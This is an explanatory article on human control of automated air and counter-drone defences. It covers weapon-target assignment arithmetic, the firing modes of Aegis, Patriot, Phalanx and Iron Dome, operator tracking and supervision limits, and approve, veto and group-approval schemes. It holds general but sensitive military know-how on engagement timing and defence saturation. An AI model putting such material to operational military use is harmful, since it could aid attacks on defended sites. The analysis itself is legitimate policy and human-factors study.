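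A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the software raised one false alarm every five days on average, and a camera operator wrongly confirmed one in 20 of them, only one would get past both checks every 100 days. In practice the mistakes often overlap. A party balloon can look like a drone both to a radar and to a tired person at a screen. Errors also repeat, so the average of one every five days could come from a single scheduled flight that the software misreads every time it passes.

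If a person must look at the object before the system fires, a false alarm may take only a few minutes of their attention, but in a mode that fires automatically, the wrong label may be enough to trigger a shot.

### Which weapon for which threat

The system has to rank the threats before it can assign weapons to them. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that use an object's type, path, history and distance from what it might attack to estimate how likely it is to hit something important. If there are more threats than the defence can handle, the system selects the worst.

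The weapon-target assignment problem is then to share out the weapons so that the expected value of what leaks through is as small as possible:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the damage that threat j would do, pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i stops it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i fires at threat j and 0 if not. Each weapon fires at one threat, and the product is the chance that a threat survives every weapon fired at it.

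Take a base with one missile and one laser and three approaching threats. The numbers are invented.

| Threat | Damage if it gets through | Chance the missile stops it | Chance the laser stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large drone heading for the fuel store | 10 | 80% | 70% |
| Cruise missile heading for an empty hangar | 6 | 70% | 10% |
| Small drone heading for a parked lorry | 2 | 60% | 80% |

If nobody fires, the expected damage is 18. The best of the nine possible plans reduces it to 6.8 by using the laser on the large drone and the missile on the cruise missile, and letting the small drone through. An obvious plan, which uses the missile, the stronger weapon, on the large drone and the laser on the small one, leaves 2 + 6 + 0.4 = 8.4.

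The best plan depends on the damage values, which people have to supply. If the lorry were worth 5 instead of 2, the obvious plan would become the best one, both weapons would change targets, and neither would fire at the cruise missile. An officer who sets these values in advance therefore influences every later assignment, perhaps more than the operator who approves one of them.

There are nine ways to assign two weapons to three threats, and a person could check them all on paper. With ten weapons and ten threats, there are ten billion. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) credits Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. According to Pytlak and colleagues, a program that works directly on the formula takes several tens of minutes or more for 200 weapons and 200 targets. A defence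 typically needs the answer within a few seconds, as *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) notes.

According to *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), researchers therefore turned to heuristics, which find a good plan quickly but don't guarantee the best one. A simple heuristic assigns weapons one at a time, each to the target where it most reduces the expected damage. In the example, it would choose the plan that leaves an expected damage of 8.4.

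Exact methods have also improved. They start with a short list of weapon groups for each target and add a group only if it would improve the result, which avoids searching every plan. According to Pytlak and colleagues, recent versions can handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets in the static problem, where all the threats are known at the start and timing plays no part. For threats that keep arriving, Pytlak and colleagues propose planning several stages ahead, carrying out only the first, and then planning again with the latest tracks.

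For a base with a few lasers, the number of possible assignments is probably a minor concern. Four lasers and 20 drones allow 160,000 assignments, which an ordinary computer can check almost instantly. Bad inputs are more likely to spoil the plan. The chance that a laser stops a particular drone depends on haze, distance and the drone's skin, and if the table of these chances is wrong, an exact calculation will still give a wrong answer. A laser also takes its targets one after another, so their order matters, but the static formula doesn't include it.

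Microwave weapons do not fit the formula, because the formula assigns each weapon to a single threat. A planner would have to choose a direction for the beam and count everything inside it, including a penalty for any friendly drone. The planner can apply that penalty only if the system has identified the drone correctly.

### What the crew sets and what it can still stop

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. The crew's part varies with the mode:

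| System and mode | What the crew sets | What the software does | What the crew can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Auto SM | Criteria for a threat | Finds matching tracks and alerts the crew | Any shot, since a person must start each engagement |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Criteria for a threat | Fires at matching tracks | An engagement in progress |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Manual or automatic identification | Ranks threats and recommends engagements | Any shot, by withholding approval |
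| Patriot, automatic | The mode and the readiness of the launchers | Fires at matching tracks | The launch, or a missile already in flight |
| Phalanx, automatic | The mode | Searches, tracks, fires and checks the result | Further firing, but not shells in the air |
| Iron Dome, with operator approval | The areas to protect | Predicts the impact point and proposes a firing plan | The plan, before launch |

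On Aegis, the crew sets the criteria through computer settings that the Navy calls doctrine. The US military specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* describes people entering doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats. For example, a crew might set the system to treat anything as hostile if it approaches above a certain speed, below a certain height and without an IFF answer.

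Kahn and colleagues describe separate doctrines for sending IFF queries, assigning identities and dropping tracks. The crew can switch on these doctrines individually or together. The drop-track doctrine removes tracks from the display if they match set criteria for false ones, such as echoes from weather. This keeps the screen readable, but operators cannot question a track they can no longer see. Several sailors can still identify tracks by hand even when the automatic functions are on.

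Patriot's crew has less room to intervene once the system is in automatic mode. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, calls the mode mostly "all-or-none" in *Patriot Wars*. An engineer at the main contractor told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, whereas Patriot shares its airspace with friendly and civilian aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. By 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues.

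Hawley accepts automation against ballistic missiles, because these engagements are too fast and complex for a person to direct each step and the semi-automatic mode does not give enough support. The problem is that a single switch changes so much at once. During the 2003 war, commanders improvised by leaving the system in automatic mode and putting the launchers on standby to keep it from firing. The system could then fire as soon as a launcher returned to ready, which contributed to one of that war's accidents.

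Phalanx leaves its operators the least time to intervene. The U.S. Navy describes it as the only deployed close-in weapon that performs every step itself, from searching for targets to checking whether they were destroyed. Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the Navy uses such weapons when a threat is seconds from impact and a person could not react fast enough. A sailor can do little in that time except hold back a second burst, so the more useful decision is whether automatic mode should be on at all when friendly aircraft are near.

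Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land. If the rocket is heading for empty ground, the system recommends not launching an interceptor, according to AFCEA's *Iron Dome and the Next Anti-Missile Weapon*. Otherwise it proposes a firing plan within a split second and requests permission to launch. The operator can approve the plan, choose another or pick a launcher by hand, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. Approval is easier here than in most air defence because a rocket's arc shows both what it is and where it will fall, while an operator approving a shot at a slow drone can't rely on such a calculation.

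## How many moving targets a person can follow and decide on

To keep up with a raid, an operator has to follow moving objects on a screen, choose what to do about each one, and supervise machines that do most of the work. Psychologists and engineers have measured these abilities separately and found very different limits. Most people can follow about four identical moving dots, and they can choose between eight familiar signals in less than a second. One person can supervise from one to a hundred machines, depending on how much attention each machine needs.

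### Following objects by eye

The standard test of how well people follow moving targets is multiple-object tracking. In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) showed seven students ten identical plus signs, one to five of which flashed for ten seconds. All ten then moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on a fixed point in the middle of the screen. At some point a solid square briefly replaced one of the signs, and the students had to press a key if that sign was one that had flashed. Because the signs looked the same, a student could know this only by having followed the ones that flashed.

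With five signs to follow, the students were right 85.6 per cent of the time. Individual error rates ranged from 6 to 28 per cent, and everyone did worse and responded more slowly as the number of signs rose. In a second experiment, eleven other students followed four signs out of eight, at higher speeds, and got 87 per cent right. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that someone who checked the four signs one after another would have got at most 40 per cent right, so people must be able to follow several objects at once.

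For years, experiments of this kind kept giving a limit of about four objects. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, showed that the number depends on speed. Their observers saw 16 circles, with between one and eight marked as targets, and adjusted the speed until they found the fastest at which they could still follow every target for about five seconds. In a later check at these personal limits, the 12 observers whose data counted were right about 94 per cent of the time. They could follow up to eight slow circles but only one at the highest speed. Going from one target to two lowered the speed limit by 30 per cent, and each further target lowered it again. The results roughly fit this formula:

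speed limit for n objects ≈ speed limit for one object × (1 − log n ÷ log 8)

The highest speed at which a person can follow four objects is a third of the highest speed for one. Alvarez and Franconeri suggest that people divide a limited amount of attention among the objects they follow. The more objects there are, the less precisely people know where each one is and the more easily they confuse it with a neighbour.

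People are also better at tracking where objects are than what they are. Holcombe's *Attending to Moving Objects* (2023) reports a higher capacity for positions than for features such as colour and shape. *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* found that observers who had successfully followed a set of objects were poor at recalling which was which. An operator might therefore keep track of four drones but forget which was friendly.

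Crowding is a much bigger problem than speed on a map display, where targets rarely move too fast to follow. On a map 50 centimetres wide that shows 20 kilometres and is viewed from 60 centimetres away, a drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour moves little more than a millimetre a second. That is about a tenth of the speed of the slowest signs in the 1988 experiment. Alvarez and Franconeri always kept their circles at least four degrees of visual angle apart, which on this map would be about 1.7 kilometres. Two drones flying ten metres apart would be a quarter of a millimetre apart on the screen.

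Software does most of the tracking, so the operator has to follow objects by eye mainly when the software merges or swaps the tracks of drones flying close together. That is also when a person is most likely to confuse them.

### Choosing among known options

In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick measured how the time to respond to a signal grows with the number of signals that might appear. If all of them are equally likely, a common form of Hick's law is:

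time to choose = a + b × log₂ n

Here n is the number of options, a is the time needed to see any signal and move a finger, and b is the extra time for each doubling of n. Reasonable laboratory values are 0.2 seconds for a and 0.15 seconds for b. A person with eight options then needs 0.2 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.65 seconds, and one with 16 options needs 0.8 seconds.

These times apply to clear signals with a well-learned response to each, such as a lamp lighting up above the key to press. They get shorter with practice and longer when the signal is unexpected. The formula leaves out the time needed to find out what the signal means, which is usually most of an air defence operator's work. It also covers only a single choice, while an operator facing a drone raid has a queue of them.

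Suppose an operator has to label 20 drones as hostile, friendly, civilian or unknown. Choosing among four labels takes half a second per drone, or ten seconds for all 20. If the operator also has to study a camera picture of each drone for five seconds, that adds 100 seconds. Removing one label would save about a second in total, so simplifying the choice helps much less than supplying the evidence faster.

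### Supervising machines that run by themselves

Engineers use the word fan-out for the number of machines that one person can serve. Suppose each machine runs acceptably by itself for a time N and then needs a person's attention for a time I. A full cycle lasts N + I, and each machine takes up I of the person's time in every cycle. The number of machines that fit into the cycle is therefore:

fan-out = (N + I) ÷ I = N ÷ I + 1

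If a machine runs for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can serve five such machines. While one gets attention, the other four run by themselves.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this is too optimistic because it leaves out waiting. Two machines may need help at the same moment, so that one has to queue. The operator may also fail to notice that a machine needs help at all. If W is the average wait, the formula becomes:

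fan-out = N ÷ (I + W) + 1

With a wait of 15 seconds, the operator in the example can serve three machines instead of five.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated armed drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves. The participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, with most versions of the software, gave the commands to arm and fire. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that called for a new plan and one with 13. After selecting a drone with a problem, participants took an average of 81.5 seconds to send it a solution, more than a hundred times as long as a choice takes under Hick's law.

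Problems that participants had not noticed caused 63 per cent of the waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the harder session by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. Only three people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough. They still suggest that a designer who only shortens the time each machine needs will miss the largest cause of delay.

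The basic formula also applies to lasers. The 30-kilowatt laser in the earlier example takes 4.9 seconds per drone. If a person needs three seconds to approve each shot, the fan-out is 4.9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 2.6, so one person can keep two lasers busy. A 300-kilowatt laser takes 2.3 seconds per drone, which gives a fan-out of 1.8, so one person can keep only one busy. A more powerful laser needs more of the operator's attention per minute, even though each decision is no harder.

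### The missile experiment

In a 2007 experiment, Cummings and Guerlain tested how many missiles in flight one person could supervise. They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that flew themselves. When an urgent new target came up, the participant had to pick a missile and redirect it, while also answering messages of varying difficulty. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, add that participants short of time often picked a missile that was good enough rather than the best one.

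With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was happening around them. Performance had therefore already declined at 16, although Chen and colleagues describe 16 as the most that a participant could control before it declined. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) gives the limit as 12, which fits the results better. The experiment tested no number between 12 and 16, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Air traffic controllers show a similar pattern, handling 17 aircraft less well than 10 or 11.

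The experiment also supported a rule of thumb that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. This lowers the fan-out further, because the basic formula assumes that the operator can work without a break. If each machine needs ten seconds of attention every two minutes, the formula allows 12 machines, but a planner who wants to stay below 70 per cent can assign only eight.

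The missiles in the experiment were all friendly, reported their positions and went where the participant sent them, so the result does not show that one person can handle 12 hostile drones. Participants did not have to identify the missiles, which could also continue unattended until someone had time for them. An operator has to deal with an attacking drone before it arrives. Other experiments have produced figures of four, five or eight vehicles per person, but Cummings, Bruni and colleagues doubt that the numbers are comparable, because the meaning of "control" and the amount of automation vary between experiments.

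### Students, simulations and trained crews

Many participants in these experiments were students, and trained crews probably do somewhat better at following objects. Alvarez and Franconeri cite experiments in which experts and people who play video games could follow more objects than others. The gain is probably too small to matter against a swarm, because even someone who could follow twice as many objects as the average student would lose track of most of 49 identical drones.

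Decision times carry over less well, and real crews might be faster or slower than the participants. Cummings and Mitchell ran their simulation several times faster than real time to fit a strike lasting hours into 30 minutes, so problems came closer together than on a real mission. Trained crews also know their equipment better than someone with two hours of practice. But the participants were rested, knew that something would soon happen, and could not kill anyone by mistake. A crew at a quiet base may watch for weeks without seeing a hostile drone, and their attention fades.

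Experience does not remove the effect of time pressure either. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots who were short of time decided faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the information they had. A trained crew may therefore keep up with a fast raid partly by checking less of the available information.

### Commanding and watching swarms

One person can direct far more than 12 machines by giving orders to groups. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. In a US military research exercise in November 2021, two trained commanders worked in shifts, each directing a swarm of drones and ground robots alone through a virtual-reality headset. When a commander ordered a search of a building, for example, software picked suitable robots nearby, planned their routes and replaced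 any whose batteries ran low. Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from body measurements, speech and other signs, and 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 estimates fell in the overload range.

Identification was easy in the exercise, however, because printed tags stood in for hostile fighters, civilians and explosives, and the robots' cameras read the tags automatically. The result is good evidence that one person can command 100 machines, but not that they can judge what 100 unknown objects are.

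In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteer had to name its colour. When a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before, volunteers were less accurate than when the number stayed the same. Smaller changes made little difference to accuracy, though volunteers often still felt strained after the number had dropped slightly. If the same holds for air defence, a second group of drones that appears suddenly would be harder to handle than the same number arriving a few at a time. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of this monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

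Developers of defensive swarms want to give people much the same role. DroneXL (2026) reported a US Africa Command test in which a swarm of defending drones launched as soon as an operator approved the engagement. George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026) describes software meant to let one or two people manage hundreds of robots. This is still a goal, and experiments with swarms support it much more strongly for giving orders than for identifying targets.

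### What displays, decision aids and grouping can gain

Better displays mainly shorten the time an operator spends looking for evidence. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) draws on trials of counter-drone systems from several makers. It recommends that one click on a track should turn the camera towards it, and that the latest picture, the recent path and any radio identification should appear side by side. If this saved four seconds per object, an operator would save 80 seconds over 20 objects.

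Doroftei and colleagues also advise designers to combine alerts that arrive close together, and to cluster low-priority tracks when the screen fills up. However, an operator is less likely to question a clustered track. They also recommend showing how uncertain each track and label is. Cummings and Mitchell's analysis of the four-drone experiment, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, supports this advice, since participants tended to treat all probabilities alike when the display did not show the uncertainty.

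Decision aids have a more mixed record. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) compared the four versions of the software in the same experiment. The most automated version armed and fired by itself unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. It scored best on several measures, but its users destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often, possibly because they accepted the software's choices without enough checking. The version that predicted busy periods and suggested changes did worst. Its users tried to perfect the whole schedule for all four drones and neglected immediate events.

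Cummings, Bruni and colleagues review earlier experiments with up to four drones, whose results favoured software that waits for approval over software that acts unless stopped. Workload may partly explain this, since each approval is another task and a busy operator can run out of time for them.

Grouping could bring the largest gain, because it can turn 49 decisions into one. It also makes each approval more likely to include a friendly drone. Suppose each drone in a group has a 1 per cent chance of being friendly, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is friendly is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n drones, or 11 per cent for 12 drones and 39 per cent for 49. Looking closely at one or two drones would barely change those figures. To approve the group, the operator needs evidence that covers all of it, such as a radar track showing that every drone took off from the same enemy position.

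## Whether a person can approve or veto each shot

In April 2021 General Mike Murray, who then ran the US Army command that plans its future weapons, described a swarm of a hundred or more drones flying low and jamming the defenders' sensors until the last moment. Could a person pick out the most urgent ones, he asked, and then "make 100 individual engagement decisions"? Breaking Defense reported the speech, which contains the usual case for letting an air defence fire by itself. Set out step by step, this time-budget argument runs:

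1. An approaching threat leaves a fixed time in which to stop it.
2. A considered decision to fire takes a person some minimum time.
3. Many threats arrive together.
4. If a person has to approve each shot, some threats therefore get through.
5. So the defence needs machines to make the decisions.

The conclusion depends on how long each of these things takes, but Murray's example, as reported, doesn't include a speed, a distance or a time per decision.

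### The time a threat leaves

The time available follows from distance and speed:

time available = (distance at first track − distance of the last useful interception) ÷ speed

A defender can lengthen this time only before an object appears on the radar, for example by placing a radar further forward.

A missile flying at 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, reaches the ship about 36 seconds after it is first seen at 25 kilometres. If the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least five kilometres from the ship, the crew has about 24 seconds from first sight to launch. If they want time for a second shot in case the first misses, and need three seconds to see that it has missed, they have to launch the first within ten seconds. A radar that takes four seconds to confirm the track leaves six for identification and approval. A person who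 needs five seconds per approval could approve fire on one such missile with time for a second shot, or on three with a single shot each.

The figures above are invented, but real crews describe similar ones. In early 2024, US destroyers in the Red Sea were shooting down ballistic missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The captain of the USS *Mason* said he could see such a missile one to two minutes out and had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, which reproduces a CBS television report. His decision therefore takes at most a quarter of the time. Detection, identification and the interceptor's flight presumably take most of the rest, so speeding up any of them would give him longer to think.

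A crew can also do some of its thinking before a missile is launched. A rear admiral in the same broadcast said that Houthi surveillance drones had appeared five or ten minutes before an attack. A crew that treats such a drone as a warning can use those minutes to find out which friendly aircraft are nearby, often the slowest part of identification.

### The time a decision takes

A person can sometimes make a good decision in seconds. Scharre recounts an American air attack in Serbia in 1999, in which a crew member steered a weapon towards a suspected radar site using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member turned the weapon into an empty field. The crew had recognised the mistake and acted on it within nine seconds. However, they were watching only one target,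 and recognising a steeple is much easier than telling who owns a small drone.

Pressing a button takes less than a second, so the minimum time needed to approve or veto a shot depends almost entirely on what the person has to establish first. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, objects that the military phrase "human in the loop" sets no threshold for how involved the human must be. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little or no judgement.

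van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, argue that control is meaningful only if the person has enough time to decide and to become aware of the context. They warn designers against giving people an impossible task, because the operator then takes the blame for a fault in the design. An air defence that demands fifty approvals in ten seconds would be such a design, even though a person approved every shot.

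When there is very little time to decide, a person may even make the result worse. Scharre reported in 2016 that a person and a computer together played better chess than a computer alone in slow games, but that the person added nothing, and might introduce errors, when there were only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. Chess is an imperfect comparison because the computer sees the whole board, whereas an air defence operator may know something that the system does not, such as that a neighbouring unit has just launched its own drone. If the operator has no such information and no time to look for any, requiring approval mostly adds delay.

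### Fifty drones together

The pressure on an operator depends on how fast threats move and how close together they arrive, not just on their number. During the destroyer USS *Carney*'s deployment in the Middle East, the Houthis fired twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over a ten-hour period, according to Task & Purpose. That averages one every 43 minutes, although some may have come close together. Because missiles are fast, the crew still had only seconds to detect one and decide how to engage it. Slow drones put an operator under the same pressure only if they arrive close together.

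Suppose fifty drones fly together towards a base at 40 metres per second. The radar tracks them from five kilometres away, and the defence must stop them at least 500 metres out. The drones cover the 4,500 metres in between in 112.5 seconds. If one person needs five seconds to check each drone and approve firing at it, that person can approve shots at 22 drones before time runs out, leaving 28. This seems to strongly support the time-budget argument.

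The base has only one laser, which reaches two kilometres and needs five seconds per target, close to the service rate worked out earlier for a 30-kilowatt weapon. The drones spend 37.5 seconds within its range, so it can stop seven. By the time the first drones come within range, 75 seconds have passed and the operator has already approved 15. The operator therefore never delays the laser, and replacing the operator with software would not stop any more drones. Even if the operator took 15 seconds over each drone instead of five, the laser would still stop seven.

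The result changes as the base gets more or different weapons:

| Weapon | Drones it could stop | Drones one person could clear in time | Slower part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laser | 7 | 21 | Laser |
| Three lasers | 21 | 21 | Neither |
| Four lasers | 28 | 21 | Person |
| One microwave weapon | 50, if all are inside the beam | 20 | Person |

The operator can approve laser shots at 21 drones in time, not 22, because the last approval comes too late for a five-second burn. With a fourth laser, the operator becomes the slowest part of the system. A 300-kilowatt laser that takes 2.3 seconds per drone would stop 16 by itself, so two of them would also outpace the operator.

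A microwave weapon that reaches one kilometre has the drones in range for 12.5 seconds. If they all fit inside the beam, one burst may be enough, and a person can easily authorise it in that time. But when the drones come within range, 100 seconds after the radar first tracked them, the operator has checked only 20. Waiting until the last moment would allow two more checks but leave no time for a second burst if the first failed. Either way, more than half of the objects in the beam would be unchecked.

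The single-laser result depends on the operator being able to identify drones before they come within the laser's range. If the camera picture becomes good enough only at two kilometres, when the laser could already be firing, the first burn has to wait for the first check, and the laser stops six drones instead of seven. Of the 44 drones that then get through, one does so because of the approval step and the rest because there is only one laser.

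*UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012), a simulation study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, also found that weapons were the main limit. In the simulation, eight drones attacked a destroyer at 69 metres per second, and the ship's sensors could first detect them at 1,000 metres. Over 500 runs, an average of 3.82 drones hit the ship. Improving the weapons reduced hits more than improving the sensors did, and adding Phalanx guns lowered the average to 2.50.

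Balbuena and colleagues used placeholder values to keep the work unclassified, so the numbers don't describe a real ship. Their model allows time for the guns to acquire a target, fire, check the result and move on, but none for a person to approve each target. Drones at that speed cover 1,000 metres in about 14 seconds, which is long enough for two five-second approvals. The simulated guns stopped nearly half of the eight drones, so a person approving each target separately would have been slower than the guns.

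### More people, more warning, fewer decisions

Individual approval can therefore let drones through, but software does not necessarily have to decide instead. Faris (2026), in *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, argues that the limit on human control is the ratio between the number of engagement options a system produces in a given time and the time a person needs to question them. Faris bases this on a comparison of published accounts of Israeli and Iranian systems, not on measurements of operators. In the raid, for example, fifty checks of five seconds each take 250 seconds, more than twice the 112.5 seconds the operator has. A defence can add people or warning time, or reduce the number of decisions a person has to make.

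The table applies five remedies to the raid, for a base with a microwave weapon that fires when the drones reach one kilometre:

| Remedy | What it gains | What a person has judged before the burst |
|---|---|---|
| Three operators | Time to check all 50 drones | Each drone, for five seconds |
| Tracking from 11 kilometres | Time for one operator to check all 50 | Each drone, often from a distant picture |
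| Approval by group | One decision, with up to 100 seconds for it | What the drones have in common |
| Approval by exception | Ten decisions if 40 cases are clear | The ten unclear drones |
| Veto with a countdown | No wait for a person's approval | Whichever drones the operator gets to |

Adding operators keeps the most control, because someone still looks at every object. Three people could make 60 checks in 100 seconds. Each would need a separate camera, and the software would have to divide the drones among them so that no two checked the same one. The main drawback is staffing, because keeping three operators at their screens around the clock takes at least nine people in eight-hour shifts, at a base that may never be raided. At the base with one laser, the extra operators would not stop any more drones.

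Earlier detection helps greatly against slow drones but hardly at all against fast missiles. Each extra kilometre of warning adds 25 seconds against a drone at 40 metres per second, enough for five more approvals, but only 1.4 seconds against the missile at 700 metres per second. Even with more time, the operator may not be able to identify the target sooner, because the radar may track a small drone at 11 kilometres while the camera shows only a dot.

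#### Approval by group

An operator making one decision for all fifty drones could spend most of the 100 seconds on a question about the whole group, such as where it took off, and could ask a neighbouring unit whether it has anything in the air. This may be a better use of the time than fifty hurried looks at a camera picture when the swarm is compact and comes from known enemy territory. But the evidence has to cover every drone, as the earlier arithmetic on group size showed.

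How the system defines the group determines what the operator has approved. If the approval covers a list of fifty tracks, a fifty-first object that appears later needs a new decision, but if it covers everything in a patch of sky, the new object is included automatically. A microwave burst strikes whatever is inside the beam when it fires, so a list protects objects that aren't on it only if the weapon also holds fire when one of them enters the beam. At 40 metres per second, a friendly drone that was 400 metres outside the beam when the operator gave approval could be inside it ten seconds later. A designer could make each approval expire after a few seconds, or cancel it when a new track approaches the beam. Both safeguards delay firing, and an enemy who learned of the second could send in extra drones one by one to keep cancelling the approval.

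Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise while it is happening. Prior control gives people more time to deliberate, but they know less about the situation. Group approval lies between the two, since the operator decides during the raid but approves a category of objects rather than each one.

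#### Approval by exception

With approval by exception, software clears the cases it classifies with high confidence and refers the rest to a person. If it clears 40 of the 50 drones, the operator has ten seconds for each of the other ten, twice as long as before.

The operator never sees the cases in which the software is confident and wrong. If the software gets one clear case in a hundred wrong, and its mistakes are independent, there is a 33 per cent chance of at least one mistake among the 40. Requiring more confidence lowers that risk, but it sends more drones to the operator and uses up the time the method was meant to save. The method therefore works best where friendly aircraft reliably identify themselves and worst where small drones from both sides share the sky.

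#### A veto with a countdown

If the operator must approve each shot, the 28 drones in the raid that go unchecked survive. With a veto, the system announces each target and fires when the countdown ends unless the operator stops it, so it would fire at those 28 drones too.

A countdown also gives the operator less time than its length suggests, because several countdowns can run at once. Four lasers that each take five seconds per target together engage a new target every 1.25 seconds. If every target has a ten-second countdown, eight countdowns are running at any moment, and the operator has an average of 1.25 seconds for each target. With one laser, the operator has five seconds per target, the same as for an individual approval. If a microwave weapon gives a single ten-second countdown for all fifty drones, the operator can check two before it fires. A longer countdown would help only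 if it began earlier, while the drones were still out of range.

Experiments on vetoes do not always test this arrangement. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) had 41 people work with four simulated drones that found soldiers and classified them as friendly, hostile or neither. In the condition called "veto", the software marked the target on a map without a countdown and then informed the participant. The participant could change the mark afterwards, but an operator can't reverse a microwave pulse after firing it.

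Rebensky and colleagues also cite earlier research that suggests why people do better with software that needs their consent before it acts. When people could only override the software's actions, they were less aware of the situation and so less able to step in when they had to. This fits the mistakes that participants with a 30-second veto made in the four-drone experiment. A veto is most useful when the operator already has a reason to expect a particular mistake, for example because a friendly drone is due back in the next few minutes.

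If the link to the operator fails, a weapon that needs approval for each shot stops firing. When the operator has only a veto, the designer must choose between the two designs Scharre distinguishes, one that stops engaging and one that carries on as a fully autonomous weapon. Most current systems largely avoid this problem because their crews are on the same ship or base, have wired connections, and can switch the weapon off by hand.

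### Deaths from delay

Requiring a person to approve every shot can lead to the deaths of people the defence is meant to protect. In January 2024, a drone strike on a base in Jordan killed three American service members, according to CBS News. CBS News does not attribute the deaths to a slow decision, but the strike shows what a single drone can do if it gets through. In the Red Sea, a US destroyer used its last-resort gun to stop a cruise missile a mile away, according to Rev. At 250 metres per second, a typical speed for such missiles, it would have reached the ship in about six seconds. If approving the shot had taken five seconds, the crew would have had almost no time to fire.

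Checking a target is worth the delay, if one simply counts expected deaths, when:

p × c × F > (1 − p) × d × H

Here p is the chance that the object is friendly or civilian, c is the chance that a check would reveal this, and F is the number of people a mistaken shot would kill. d is how much the delay raises the chance that a hostile object gets through, and H is the average number of people it would then kill.

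Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a track is a helicopter with four people aboard, and that otherwise it is a hostile drone that would kill one person if it got through. If a check would reveal the helicopter nine times in ten, it saves 0.072 lives on average. If the delay raises the drone's chance of getting through by ten percentage points, it causes 0.098 deaths on average, so the crew should fire at once. If the delay raises that chance by only five points, it causes 0.049 deaths and the crew should check. Many people would give more weight to a death caused by their own side's weapon than to one that it failed to prevent, which would favour checking in more cases.

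The value of d therefore matters a great deal, and it is often zero. The laser cannot reach the fifty drones while they fly from five kilometres away to two, so the operator can spend those 75 seconds on checks without adding to anyone's risk. Delay starts to cause deaths when a weapon that could fire has to wait for approval.

Officials tend to pass over this distinction in their statements. DiNapoli quotes a US general who told senators in 2020 that humans should move "on the loop" so that decisions could happen "at the speed of relevance", without giving a time in seconds. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that its rules for small drones still required a human in the loop. Three years later the Pentagon's chief AI officer doubted that this was still possible for every autonomous decision. In the remarks DiNapoli quotes, neither the colonel nor the AI officer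 gives a measurement of how long approval takes.

There is also evidence that approval can be quick enough. Scharre argues that many systems could keep a person in the loop with little delay, because the person would only have to authorise targets while the machine aimed. His main example is C-RAM, an American gun system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. It automatically marks off the sky around friendly aircraft, and an operator confirms that the target is a rocket or shell before pressing a button. Breaking Defense, however, lists C-RAM among the systems that already fire automatically. Both accounts may be right, since a weapon can have several modes.

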